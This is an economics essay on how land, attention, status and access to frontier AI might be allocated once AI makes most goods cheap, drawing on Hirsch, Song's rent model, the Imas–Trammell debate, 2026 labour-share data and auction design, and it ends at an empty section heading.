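# Allocating land, status, attention and access to frontier AI when most goods are abundant

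## What stays scarce when production becomes cheap

Economists call a good scarce when people would take more of it than exists if it were free. Most goods are scarce in this sense, and the usual remedy is to produce more of them. Machines and better methods turned cotton shirts and electric light from luxuries into ordinary purchases. Artificial intelligence (AI) may do something similar for mental work. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey, predicts that the cost of producing one more unit of information, design, analysis and many other cognitive services will become very low, while physical resources, land, energy and human time will stay limited. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, adds location, energy connections and specialised computing capacity to the list of things whose supply is fixed or adjusts slowly.

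No country has reached general material abundance, so its consequences have to be inferred from theory and from goods that are already cheap. Even if food, clothes, software and legal advice cost almost nothing, a flat overlooking the park would still house one household, a day would still have twenty-four hours, and a race would still have one winner. People would still need a rule for deciding who gets the flat. An *allocation mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what people report, bid or do into who gets what and who pays what. For example, children in cars give the front seat to whoever calls for it first.

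### Keynes on needs, Hirsch on supply

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever the situation of others. They feel relative needs only if meeting them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He thought absolute needs might be satisfied fairly soon, after which people would rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer. Relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

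Keynes concluded that, without important wars or population growth, humanity might solve the economic problem, or come within sight of solving it, within a century. This conclusion covers only absolute needs. Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) had already argued that no general increase in a community's wealth could satisfy the wish for wealth, because that wish came from "the desire of every one to excel every one else". Keynes's answer to this worry was a hope that morals would change once accumulating wealth lost its social importance. People would then come to see the love of money as a somewhat disgusting condition and stop applauding those who still pursued wealth.

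Sorting needs by why people feel them doesn't settle which ones growth can satisfy. Someone may want a house by the sea only to swim before breakfast, whatever the neighbours have. That need is absolute in Keynes's sense, but growth will never satisfy it for everyone who has it, because the coast is only so long. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch instead sorted goods by whether their supply can grow. His material economy consists of output that keeps rising with productivity and without loss of quality. His positional economy covers everything that is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use", a definition quoted in Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025). Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, leisure land, leadership jobs and undiscovered tourist destinations, which lose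 their charm once enough tourists discover them.

Hirsch argues that growth meets material wants first, and people then turn to the positional economy, where growth cannot help them. If nothing restricts access to a good, it gets crowded. For example, a family moves to a suburb to be near open country, and some years later another suburb stands between it and the fields. If property rights or zoning restrict access, the market in effect auctions the good, and the outcome depends on each buyer's position in the income distribution (hence, Tyssedal suggests, the word "positional"). Doubling every income would not change the order of the bidders. Competition for leadership jobs leads to harder screening, so candidates study longer for posts that earlier generations reached with less schooling. Tyssedal considers this extra schooling the most obvious case of waste, because people spend more effort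 competing for the same jobs.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, grants that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. Jobs are the weakest of Hirsch's examples. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) sets out the philosopher Christopher Freiman's argument that growth can raise the number and quality of jobs, so less educated people may gain even while others stay ahead of them. Cass replies that in practice the supply of jobs may stay fixed for a long time. Tyssedal also corrects Hirsch's description of the competition as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is exactly another's loss. A pleasant neighbourhood can usually take a few more houses before it stops being pleasant. These objections apply much less to the seafront and the top of a ranking.

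Scholars still dispute what Hirsch meant by a positional good. Schneider's *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods* (2007) interprets it as a good that satisfies some of its owners partly by raising their social status. Tyssedal interprets it as any scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply, and recommends using plainer names alongside "positional good". Two terms remove most of the confusion. A *fixed-supply good* is one whose quantity more production cannot raise, such as the corner plot on a town's main square. A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Private tutoring for a competitive exam is positional because it helps a candidate less when all the other candidates have tutors too.

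### Four sources of scarcity

The simplest reason something stays scarce after production becomes cheap is that its supply is fixed. Nobody can add land within five minutes' walk of a particular station, though builders can add floors. The owner of something in fixed supply receives a *scarcity rent*, which is income from the scarcity itself, beyond the cost of bringing the thing into use. A farmer beside a stadium who spends £2 a car on stewards and charges £30 on match days collects a scarcity rent of £28 a car. Cheap AI could push such rents up or down, depending on how people spend what they save.

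Rank is scarce by definition. A race has one first place however fast the runners become, and Cass calls goods like this "position-defined". Education as a route to a job is only "position-sensitive", since the advantage of being better educated than others depends on how employers happen to hire. A society can therefore reduce the competition over education by creating more good jobs, or by weakening the link between relative education and hiring, for instance with a rule that employers consider only the qualifications a job requires. Neither remedy makes rank itself less scarce. A runner who moves up from fourth to third also pushes someone else off the podium. The loss that one person's gain in rank imposes on those who fall behind as a result is called a *positional externality*.

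Other shortages last only as long as it takes to build something. Fair Observer, an online magazine, describes a limit on how much reliable power a county can get before the transmission system needs a decade of upgrades. *Compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, can run short in the same way, which may well be why a chatbot keeps users waiting at busy hours. A decade is long enough for the owners of the scarce capacity to get rich.

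Finally, a law or a seller can impose scarcity. The law has already allocated most water rights in the arid American West, Fair Observer notes, so even a newcomer with plenty of capital has to wait. A publisher can limit a print to 200 numbered copies when it could make 20,000. Song warns that market power, a seller's ability to hold prices up without losing its customers, can keep a price above cost even as the cost falls towards zero. A change in the rule or a new competitor can relieve this kind of scarcity, though rules often reflect a physical limit, as in the West, where rivers would be short of water under any law.

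### Land, attention, status and an edge in AI

The four goods are scarce for different mixes of these reasons. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as better ones are built.

| Good | Fixed supply | Rank | Bottleneck | Law or seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Area near a given place | The best address in town | Transport links, building capacity | Zoning and permits |
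| Attention | Hours in a human day | Top place in a list or feed | Very little | Platforms that choose what users see |
| Status | None | Nearly all of it | None | Honours with a set number of holders |
| Frontier AI | None in the long run | An edge over rivals | Chips and electric power | Developers or governments that restrict access |

Land is mainly a fixed-supply good. Much of its value doesn't depend on what other people have, since a garden gets the same sun whatever the neighbours own. But part of its value is positional. The best street is prestigious only because other streets are less so, and a house near a sought-after school is worth more partly because the school gives its pupils an advantage over others.

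AI can write any number of messages, but each reader has the same waking hours as before. Software that reads and summarises for people relieves this shortage of attention where only the information matters, but it does little for an author who wants readers or a patient who wants a nurse's company. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as commodities become cheap, spending will move towards exclusivity, status and services such as teaching and nursing, where customers are partly paying for a human being.

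Status is a person's rank relative to others, so it stays scarce even when goods are abundant. If cheaper production let everyone own a luxury watch, owning one would no longer distinguish anyone. How much this scarcity matters depends on how much people care about rank, which is an empirical question.

AI is the hardest of the four to classify because the same model can be useful in itself or useful because it is better than someone else's. A good answer to a medical question helps a patient just as much when a million other patients get one. A law firm with a stronger model than its opponent's has an edge only until the opponent gets the same model. In Cass's terms, the edge in court is position-sensitive, so a rule could weaken it, perhaps by giving both sides the same assistant. Being ahead of every other developer is position-defined, so more chips and power cannot put everybody in the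 lead, even though they can improve everybody's AI.

### Why willingness to pay mixes desire with wealth

Any method of handing out these goods needs some evidence of who wants them, and the commonest evidence is money. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up for a thing. It depends on how much the person wants the thing and on how much they would miss the money. For a purchase that is small beside someone's income, roughly:

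willingness to pay = benefit from the thing ÷ benefit from one more unit of money

A surgeon and a cleaner both want the same beach hut for the same week. If benefits could be measured in units, the hut might give the surgeon 360 units and the cleaner 800, while an extra pound might be worth 0.4 units to the surgeon and 1.6 to the cleaner. The surgeon would then pay up to £900 (360 ÷ 0.4) and the cleaner up to £500 (800 ÷ 1.6), so the surgeon would offer nearly twice as much despite gaining less than half as much from the hut. A teacher who would get 900 units from the hut, and to whom a pound is worth one unit, would also offer £900, and a seller couldn't tell from the offers whether the teacher or the surgeon would benefit more. If everyone had the same wealth and the same use for money, the order of the offers would match the order of the benefits. The further apart people are in wealth,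 the less reliable the offers are as a guide to who would gain most.

Giving everyone an equal share of a scarce good does not quite remove the difficulty. In *Note Biografiche*, a set of reflections on his father's book twenty-five years on, Donald Hirsch imagines giving every Londoner a voucher for the same amount of scarce road space. If people may sell their vouchers, poorer residents will probably end up with less of the road, because their unmet material wants are more pressing. Hirsch writes that he doesn't know whether this matters.

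Allocation mechanisms differ in how much a person's money matters. In a *uniform-price auction*, a seller offers identical units and every winner pays the same price, the highest losing bid. If five people bid £90, £70, £60, £40 and £25 for three concert tickets, the top three bidders each pay £40. *Rationing* means giving a good to only some of those who want it at the stated price, as when 1,000 people apply for 200 free places at a museum talk. A *points budget* is an allowance of artificial money that people can spend only on the goods being allocated. A summer camp might give each child 100 tokens to bid for activities, so a rich child could bid no more than anyone else.

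### Three standards for judging an allocation

*Allocative efficiency* means that things go to whoever is willing to pay the most for them. By this standard the surgeon should have the hut. This argument has force because if the cleaner had the hut and were allowed to resell it, the surgeon could offer £700 and both would prefer to trade.

A second standard is total welfare with extra weight for the poor. A *welfare weight* is how much society values one more unit of money for a given person, with the average set to 1. If society gives the surgeon a weight of 0.4 and the cleaner 1.6, giving the surgeon the hut is worth £900 × 0.4 = 360 and giving it to the cleaner is worth £500 × 1.6 = 800, so the cleaner should have it. These weights match what a pound is worth to each of them, but a society could choose weights that favour the poor more.

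How much extra weight to give the worse off is a moral question. Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) puts figures on a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family with two children must choose between moving to the city and moving to the suburb. On a rough scale of how well off they are, the children would be at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, but the city is better for the worse-off child. A weighted sum favors the city only if a unit for that child counts for more than five times a unit for the other.

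Fair procedure requires a rule to treat people with equal claims equally, and tossing a coin for the hut easily does so. On average, the toss produces £700 of willingness to pay and a weighted value of 580, so it falls short of the best result on both of the other standards. Its defenders accept this because neither person can complain that the rule favoured wealth or relied on an official's opinion of what they need.

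The better allocation can also depend on who receives the money. Suppose the surgeon wins the hut at auction for £500 and the cleaner receives all of it. The cleaner is then as well off as with the hut (500 × 1.6 = 800), and the surgeon is £400 ahead (400 × 0.4 = 160). The weighted total is 960, compared with 800 from giving the cleaner the hut for free. If they split the £500 equally, the total drops to 660, and giving the cleaner the hut is better again on this measure.

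Song also finds no overall winner in a formal model that compares cash with provision in kind, and markets with points, because no arrangement is best on private welfare, guaranteed access and equally weighted social welfare at once. Markets respond to how much people value a thing, but the results also depend on inherited purchasing power. Points can equalise access, though they stop people from swapping a place they barely want for money they would rather have.

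## How cheap production changes the price of fixed things

People don't always save money when prices fall. When flights become cheap, a family that used to drive to the coast once a year may start flying abroad three times a year and spend more on travel than before. The common prediction that AI will make land far more expensive depends on people saving money once machines produce almost everything else for very little, and using it to outbid each other for the things machines can't produce.

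### Song's rent identity

People in Song's model consume three things. An automated good stands for everything machines produce, and a fixed good stands for land or a privileged location. The third is a general resource, which people can either use directly or put into machines to make the automated good, much as energy can heat a house or run a factory. Song counts all prices in units of this resource, so it does the job of money. The symbols are:

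- M is the total amount of the resource that people have between them.
- A is the number of units of the automated good that machines make from one unit of the resource.
- q is the price of the automated good. Competition pushes it down to cost, so q = 1/A.
- X is the quantity of the automated good that people buy altogether, so qX is total spending on it.
- S is the number of units of the fixed good and p is the rent on each, so pS is total rent.
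- β and γ (beta and gamma) measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the general resource.

Song assumes that doubling the land someone uses always adds the same benefit, however much they already have, and makes the same assumption about the general resource. People with these tastes split whatever they don't spend on the automated good in a fixed ratio, paying β in rent for every γ of the resource they keep. The resource has only two uses, so the amount people keep is whatever doesn't go into machines, M − qX. Total rent is therefore:

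pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Suppose β = γ, M = 100 and there are 10 plots of land. If people spend 60 on automated goods, they keep 40 of the resource, and total rent is also 40, or 4 a plot. If spending on automated goods falls to 20, total rent rises to 80, or 8 a plot. (Total spending is then 20 + 80 + 80 = 180, which is more than 100 because landowners spend the rent they receive.) In this model, rent can't rise above 10 a plot, even if spending on automated goods falls to nothing.

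The price of automated goods doesn't appear in the formula on its own. Only total spending matters, which depends on how much more people buy. Say the price starts at 1, people buy 60 units, and the price then falls to 0.1:

| Units bought at the new price | Spending on automated goods | Total rent | Rent per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| 600 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

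The same tenfold fall in price can double the rent on land or cut it by three quarters.

The model treats the usable supply S as fixed, but if higher rents lead builders to add floors or drain marshes, S grows and the rent on each unit rises less. Song also keeps M constant, but AI might increase it. If AI helped people obtain ten times as much energy and metal, and they still put 60% of it into automated goods, rents would rise tenfold in these units.

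### How quickly people tire of cheap goods

When a good gets cheaper, total spending on it depends on how quickly people have enough of it. If paper costs a tenth as much, someone who prints shopping lists won't print ten times as many, so they will spend less on paper. But a film editor may well store twenty times as much footage when storage costs a tenth as much, and so spend twice as much on storage.

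Song measures this with *relative curvature*, written ρ (rho):

ρ = −x·v″(x) ÷ v′(x)

Here x is the amount one person has, v′(x) is the benefit of a little more, and v″(x) is the rate at which that benefit changes as x grows. So ρ is roughly the percentage by which the benefit of another unit falls when the person has 1% more. If ρ is 1, having twice as much halves the benefit of another unit. People then buy twice as much when the price halves, so they spend the same and rents don't change. Song proves that, in an economy where everyone has the same tastes and wealth, automation raises rents if ρ is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

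To check the algebra, Song solved the model for an economy with 10 units of the resource and one unit of land per person, and raised the machines' productivity 100,000-fold. With ρ = 0.6, the price of land fell from about 3.8 to almost nothing. With ρ = 1, it stayed at about 3.3. With ρ = 1.8, it rose from about 2.8 to 9.9. These results show that higher productivity can raise or lower the price of land, but not which value of ρ describes real people's demand for what AI produces.

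Finding that out would require data on how much more people buy as AI gets cheaper, and very little exists. In a 2026 podcast interview alongside the economist Philip Trammell, Imas told Dwarkesh Patel that economists don't know consumers' demand elasticities, which measure how strongly purchases respond to prices and incomes.

Evidence from computing is suggestive but mixed. Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, mentions a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold. Curvature above 1 would produce this pattern. But Patel also notes that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although the world has far more computing capacity and better chips. More capacity at a higher rent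 means more spending. Song's model predicts that automation will hold land rents down for as long as people keep finding new uses for AI this quickly.

### Who ends up using the land

The rent formula gives the price of land but doesn't say who can afford it. In Song's model a person's share of the fixed good depends on two other shares:

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

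Purchasing power here means what people have left after buying automated goods, excluding any rent they receive. The weight δ is β ÷ (β + γ), so it is one half when people want land and the general resource equally. People don't have to live on the land they own, since they can rent it out and spend the income.

Suppose a valley has two residents, a farmer who owns 70% of the land and has 30% of the purchasing power, and a software engineer with the opposite shares. With δ at one half, each uses half of the land. If a reform then splits ownership equally, the farmer uses only 40% (half of 30% plus half of 50%) and the engineer uses 60%. Equal ownership makes land use less equal because the farmer's larger rents had made up for a low income.

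If the engineer had started with 70% of both, the reform would have cut the engineer's use of the land from 70% to 60%. So the effect of the reform depends on whether the same people are ahead on both counts. Song writes this as a formula for inequality of access:

H(access) = (1 − δ)² H(purchasing power) + δ² H(land) + 2δ(1 − δ) Ω

H is the sum of the squared gaps between each person's share and an equal share. Ω (omega) is the sum of each person's gap in purchasing power multiplied by their gap in land, so it is positive when people with more money also own more land. Before the reform, the three terms in the valley are 0.02, 0.02 and −0.04, which sum to zero. Equalising land removes the second and third terms, leaving 0.02.

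Song ran the same comparison with 200 simulated people, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. When the richest people owned the most land, equalising land cut the Gini coefficient for access from 0.23 to 0.12. When the richest owned the least, equalising land raised it from 0 to 0.12. Richer households probably own more land in most countries, so the first case is probably more common. But some people have valuable land and little cash, such as pensioners who bought homes in a neighbourhood before it became fashionable, and equalising land could leave them with less space. Song argues similarly that owning compute gives an advantage in access only while compute earns a rent.

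Giving cash to poorer people can also raise rents. In Song's model, a transfer's effect on the price of land depends on how much of an extra pound each side would spend on land. If a retired couple would spend 15p of an extra pound on space and a young family would spend 40p, moving money from the couple to the family raises rents. The family still gets more space, but all other renters pay more.

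### Human services as a rival for the savings

People could also spend their savings on things that take a lot of human time, which is limited, like land. The economist William Baumol argued in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) that such things become more expensive as everything else becomes cheaper.

Imagine a factory worker makes 10 mugs an hour, a hairdresser does two haircuts an hour, and both earn £20 an hour. Ignoring other costs, a mug costs £2 and a haircut costs £10, the same as five mugs. New machines then let the factory worker make 40 mugs an hour, and the factory raises pay to £80. Salons have to match that pay, or their staff will leave for the factory. A mug still costs £2, but a haircut now costs £40, the same as 20 mugs, even though hairdressers still do two an hour. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

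The effect depends on factories competing with salons for workers. If AI ran the factories without staff, this competition would no longer raise hairdressers' pay. Their pay would then depend on how many haircuts people wanted once they were richer.

Imas thinks this second influence matters more anyway, and cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who studied *structural change*, the movement of spending and jobs from one part of an economy to another. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today less than 2% are, though the country eats more than it did. As Imas reports, they estimate that income effects explain over 75% of such shifts. By that estimate, spending moved from farms to factories and then to services mainly because people got richer and wanted different things. Changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter.

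Imas predicts that AI will push spending in the same direction, towards human services and handmade goods, which he calls the *relational sector*. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. His experiments on exclusivity support the idea that people pay extra for human work when it is scarce. One coffee chain is weak evidence, and the household figures show what rich people buy today, which may differ from what everyone will buy when AI has made them rich.

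Imas expects human services such as nursing to remain a substantial part of the economy, but he accepts that land, energy and compute may also absorb a lot of income. He doesn't claim that workers' share of national income will rise or even hold steady, and he doesn't forecast rents.

### Will new goods absorb the savings?

Trammell doubts that people will run out of automated things to buy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins with a case that favours human work. Suppose a person's total benefit is:

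10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, L is the amount of human services, and e is a constant of about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of benefit and human services only 1. Even so, if L stays at 1 while K doubles from 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from about 52% to 99%, because another machine-made good is then worth almost nothing and nobody will pay much for it. This is again a case of curvature above 1, since in Trammell's formula the curvature of the benefit from machine-made goods equals K. The same reasoning would apply to land.

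Trammell then points out that history hasn't gone this way. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend nearly everything else on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending on songs is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Something similar happened with Coca-Cola on a smaller scale. Americans drink several times as much soda as they did a century ago, and the company can limit how much Coke it sells, yet the original drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because competitors kept inventing other drinks.

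Imas replies that people wanted horses only for transport and happily switched to cars, whereas some of a singer's customers want a human performer. Trammell grants that people may keep paying to watch human chess players and footballers, but he expects this taste to be too weak to matter much compared with everything AI will invent. He also objects to using the spending of today's rich to predict how everyone will spend in the future. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but performers still receive a tiny share of spending.

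The economist Joachim Hubmer's research on the United States, which both of them cite, reconciles the two observations. At any given time, richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because people have kept finding new uses for machines. Neither this research nor the history of soda settles how fast AI will create new goods, or how much people will want human company when machines can do everything else.

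Trammell's argument also weakens the case for soaring land rents, since new inventions can keep spending on automated goods high. He notes that farmers have learned to grow more food on less land. A flat near one's parents or a beach is harder to replace than a wheat field, so I expect his argument to apply less to cities and coastlines than to farmland.

The price of a fixed good can rise even as its share of spending falls. If an economy grows tenfold while land's share of spending drops from 10% to 5%, landowners collect five times as much rent.

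Labour's share of income can also fall without that income going to landowners. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all work and compute grows without limit. Wages stay positive, because using a person saves some compute, but they can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace that person. Since total compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. The model has no separate role for land, so rents on fixed things play no part in this decline.

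### What happened to land prices

Productivity has risen greatly over the past 150 years, so the history of land prices is a partial test of the idea that cheap production makes land expensive. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) tracks house prices in 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly level until the mid-twentieth century and then rose strongly, though by very different amounts in different countries. Rising land prices explain about 80% of the increase since the Second World War, and higher building costs explain most of the rest.

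The early decades don't fit the common claim well, since factories made many goods much cheaper but house prices didn't rise. Better transport is a likely reason. Railways let people live further from work and brought distant farmland into use, which increased the supply of useful land. The later boom fits the claim better, but population growth, cheaper mortgages and planning rules could all have contributed to it. AI could also push land prices either way, and could lower them, for example, by making long commutes pleasant in self-driving cars.

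*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) measures the share of income that goes to owners of capital in large rich economies, after subtracting wear and tear. That share has risen since 1948, and housing accounts for all of the long-run increase. In other industries, a fall up to the 1970s and a later rise roughly cancelled out. This is consistent with scarce places to live taking a growing part of income, but housing income covers buildings as well as land, so it isn't a pure measure of scarcity rent.

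### Productivity and wages in 2026

Output per hour in the United States is growing at about its normal rate, but it should be growing unusually fast if AI were already making production much cheaper across the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour outside farming at 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026. This is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and the same as the average since 1947.

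US productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 1.4% at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, lists early effects of AI among the possible causes of recent growth, alongside other efficiency gains and better matching of workers to jobs, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

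Labour's share of income has changed more sharply. Workers received 52.8% of the output of non-farm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau's records began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of the whole economy's income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income.

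Companies had nothing like today's models for most of the 26 years since 2000, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in labour's share. Some economists also doubt that the fall is real. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentions research by Atkinson which finds no fall when the same accounting rules are used throughout. Even if the fall is real, we can't tell from it who gained. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose 17.8% in the year to mid-2026, which could reflect market power, higher prices, more machinery or cheaper ways of working.

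The figures are weakest on land because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves owner-occupied housing out of its measure of business output. The 52.8% figure therefore misses much of the sector in which Rognlie found the long-run rise in capital's share. A direct test of Song's identity would compare places where AI became cheaper at different times, for instance because local firms' hardware suited it better, and track land rents and spending on automated goods in each. If rents consistently rose where that spending rose, after allowing for changes in total resources and the supply of land, the identity would be wrong.

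## How auctions allocate scarce things

In Song's model, rents settle at the level where people want exactly as much land as there is. The seller of two particular homes doesn't know that level in advance but can use an auction to find it.

### The uniform-price auction

Suppose a city has two identical homes to sell and four households want one each. Household A would pay up to £100,000, B £60,000, C £50,000 and D £20,000. The city holds a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction in which both winners pay the highest losing bid. If everyone bids what a home is worth to them, A and B win and pay £50,000 each.

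A household can't do better than bid its true value, whatever the others bid. Suppose B values a home at 60 and the other bids are 100, 50 and 20. B wins with any bid above 50 and always pays 50. Bidding 45 wouldn't save B any money, because C, who bid 50, would get the home instead. If C bid 70, B could win by bidding 75, but would pay 70 for a home B values at 60. B's bid decides only whether B wins, and the other bids set the price, so by bidding 60 B wins whenever the price is below 60. Li (2014), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, credits Harris and Raviv (1981) with showing that each bidder bids their true value in such an auction.

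If winners paid their own bids instead, A would try to bid just above C and would have to guess what C would bid. If A guessed too low, A could lose the home.

In 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction for a single item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Search engines have used this method to sell advertising space. People don't always see that they should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) reports that in laboratory experiments they work this out more easily when the price rises openly until one bidder is left.

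### Who gains from the sale

A and B are rich, with a welfare weight of 0.5 each, and C and D are poor, with a weight of 1.5. The total depends heavily on where the 100 of revenue goes:

| Household | Weight | Would pay | Pays | Gain | Weighted gain | Weighted gain with a quarter of the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 17.5 |
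| C | 1.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Total | | | 100 | 60 | 30 | 130 |

Weighted welfare is 30 if the city spends the money on something that benefits none of the four households, and 130 if it pays each household 25. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* uses the same accounting: when everyone gets an equal share of the revenue, each pound counts at the average welfare weight.

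C gets a quarter of whatever A and B pay, which gives C a reason to bid more than 50. Bidding 59 would raise the price to 59 and C's share of the revenue from 25 to 29.5. If a whole city shared the revenue, C's gain would be negligible.

### Several units and different goods

Honest bidding may no longer be the best strategy when a bidder wants more than one unit. Suppose A would also pay 65 for a second home, to let out. If A bids honestly for both, A wins both at B's losing bid of 60 and gains 165 − 120 = 45. If A bids for only one, A and B each win a home at 50, and A gains 100 − 50 = 50. So A bids for only one. The second home goes to B, although A would pay more for it, and the city collects 100 instead of 120. Economists call this *demand reduction*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites experiments by Kagel and Levin in which large bidders clearly reduced their demand in this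 way.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists, removes this temptation. Bidders report what each item or combination of items is worth to them, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each bidder then pays for the loss their presence causes the others:

payment = what the others would get without the bidder − what the others get with the bidder

If A did not take part, B and C would get the two homes, which are worth a total of 110 to them. If A takes both homes, B and C get nothing, so A pays 110 and gains 165 − 110 = 55. A would gain only 50 by taking one home, so A has no reason to hide demand for the second.

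The rule also works when the goods differ. Three friends want to rent cabins for a week, one by a lake and one in a forest, and each needs only one:

| | Lake cabin | Forest cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 90 | 30 |
| Omar | 80 | 60 |
| Lena | 40 | 35 |

Total value is highest, at 150, if Maya gets the lake cabin and Omar the forest cabin. Without Maya, Omar would move to the lake cabin, which is worth 20 more to him, and Lena would get the forest cabin, which is worth 35 to her. Maya therefore pays 55, the sum of those two gains. Without Omar, Lena would get the forest cabin, so he pays 35.

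Bidders do best by reporting their values honestly. After paying, a bidder is left with the total value of the allocation minus what the others would get without that bidder. No report can change the amount subtracted, so each bidder wants the seller to find the allocation with the highest true total, and honest reports let the seller do so. When the goods are identical and each bidder wants only one, the VCG payment is the highest losing bid. A and B each keep C out of a home, so each pays C's bid of 50.

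These arguments assume that bidders can pay what they bid, act separately and know what the goods are worth to them. They also leave out bidders who are harmed when a rival wins, as a company might be if a competitor got better AI.

### Bidders without cash

Che, Gale and Kim (2012), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, study people who are willing to pay a price but don't have the money. Suppose a taxi licence would earn a driver £80,000, but the driver has only £30,000 in savings and no bank will lend more. The driver would lose the auction to anyone who has £40,000 and values the licence at that amount.

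In their model, everyone has a certain amount of cash and puts a certain value on the good, and the two are unrelated. The auction price p is the one at which:

share of people with at least p in cash × share of people who value the good at p or more = units per person

For example, if cash and values are each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and there is one unit for every four people, the price is 0.5, because half the people have that much cash and half of those value the good that highly. The winners value it at 0.75 on average. Giving it to the quarter of people who value it most would raise the average to 0.875, but half of those people can't afford the price.

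Letting auction winners resell doesn't help. They value the good at 0.5 or more, so they won't sell for less, and everyone able and willing to pay more already has one. But if the seller gives the units away at random and allows resale, the average value holders place on the good rises to about 0.78, because poor people who value it highly and happen to get one can keep it. Without resale, the average is 0.5. Che and colleagues prove that this ranking of the three methods holds generally in their model, although random allocation with resale loses its advantage over an auction if enough outsiders apply only to resell.

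Kwerel and Strack, two staff members of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, argue in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) that bidders with "deep pockets" don't win because of their wealth, since investors will back whichever bidder has the best business plan. This is plausible for phone companies but less so for households. A family can borrow against its income and the resale value of a home, but not against how much it would enjoy living there.

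### Collusion and false names

The winners of a uniform-price auction can gain by paying the highest losing bidder to stay away. If C doesn't bid, the price falls from 50 to D's bid of 20, which saves A and B 30 each. Suppose A and B each pay C 10, and the city shares the revenue equally among all four. Each share falls from 25 to 10, so A, B and C each end up 5 better off and D ends up 15 worse off.

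In that case the homes still go to the households that would pay most. Under the VCG rule, collusion can also change who wins, as an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows. One company would pay 2 million for a pair of phone licences, covering the north and the south, but nothing for either alone. Two local firms would each pay half a million for one licence. If everyone bids honestly, the company gets both licences and pays 1 million. But if the local firms agree to bid 2 million each, one for the north and one for the south, they win and pay nothing. The rule charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of it. Without the northern firm, the others could get 2 million in value, and with it they still appear to get 2 million because the southern firm exaggerated its bid. The northern firm therefore pays nothing, and the same reasoning applies to the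 southern firm.

A firm could do this alone by bidding under two names, which is called *shill bidding*. Bidders also have to trust the auctioneer to report the losing bids truthfully.

### Buying to resell

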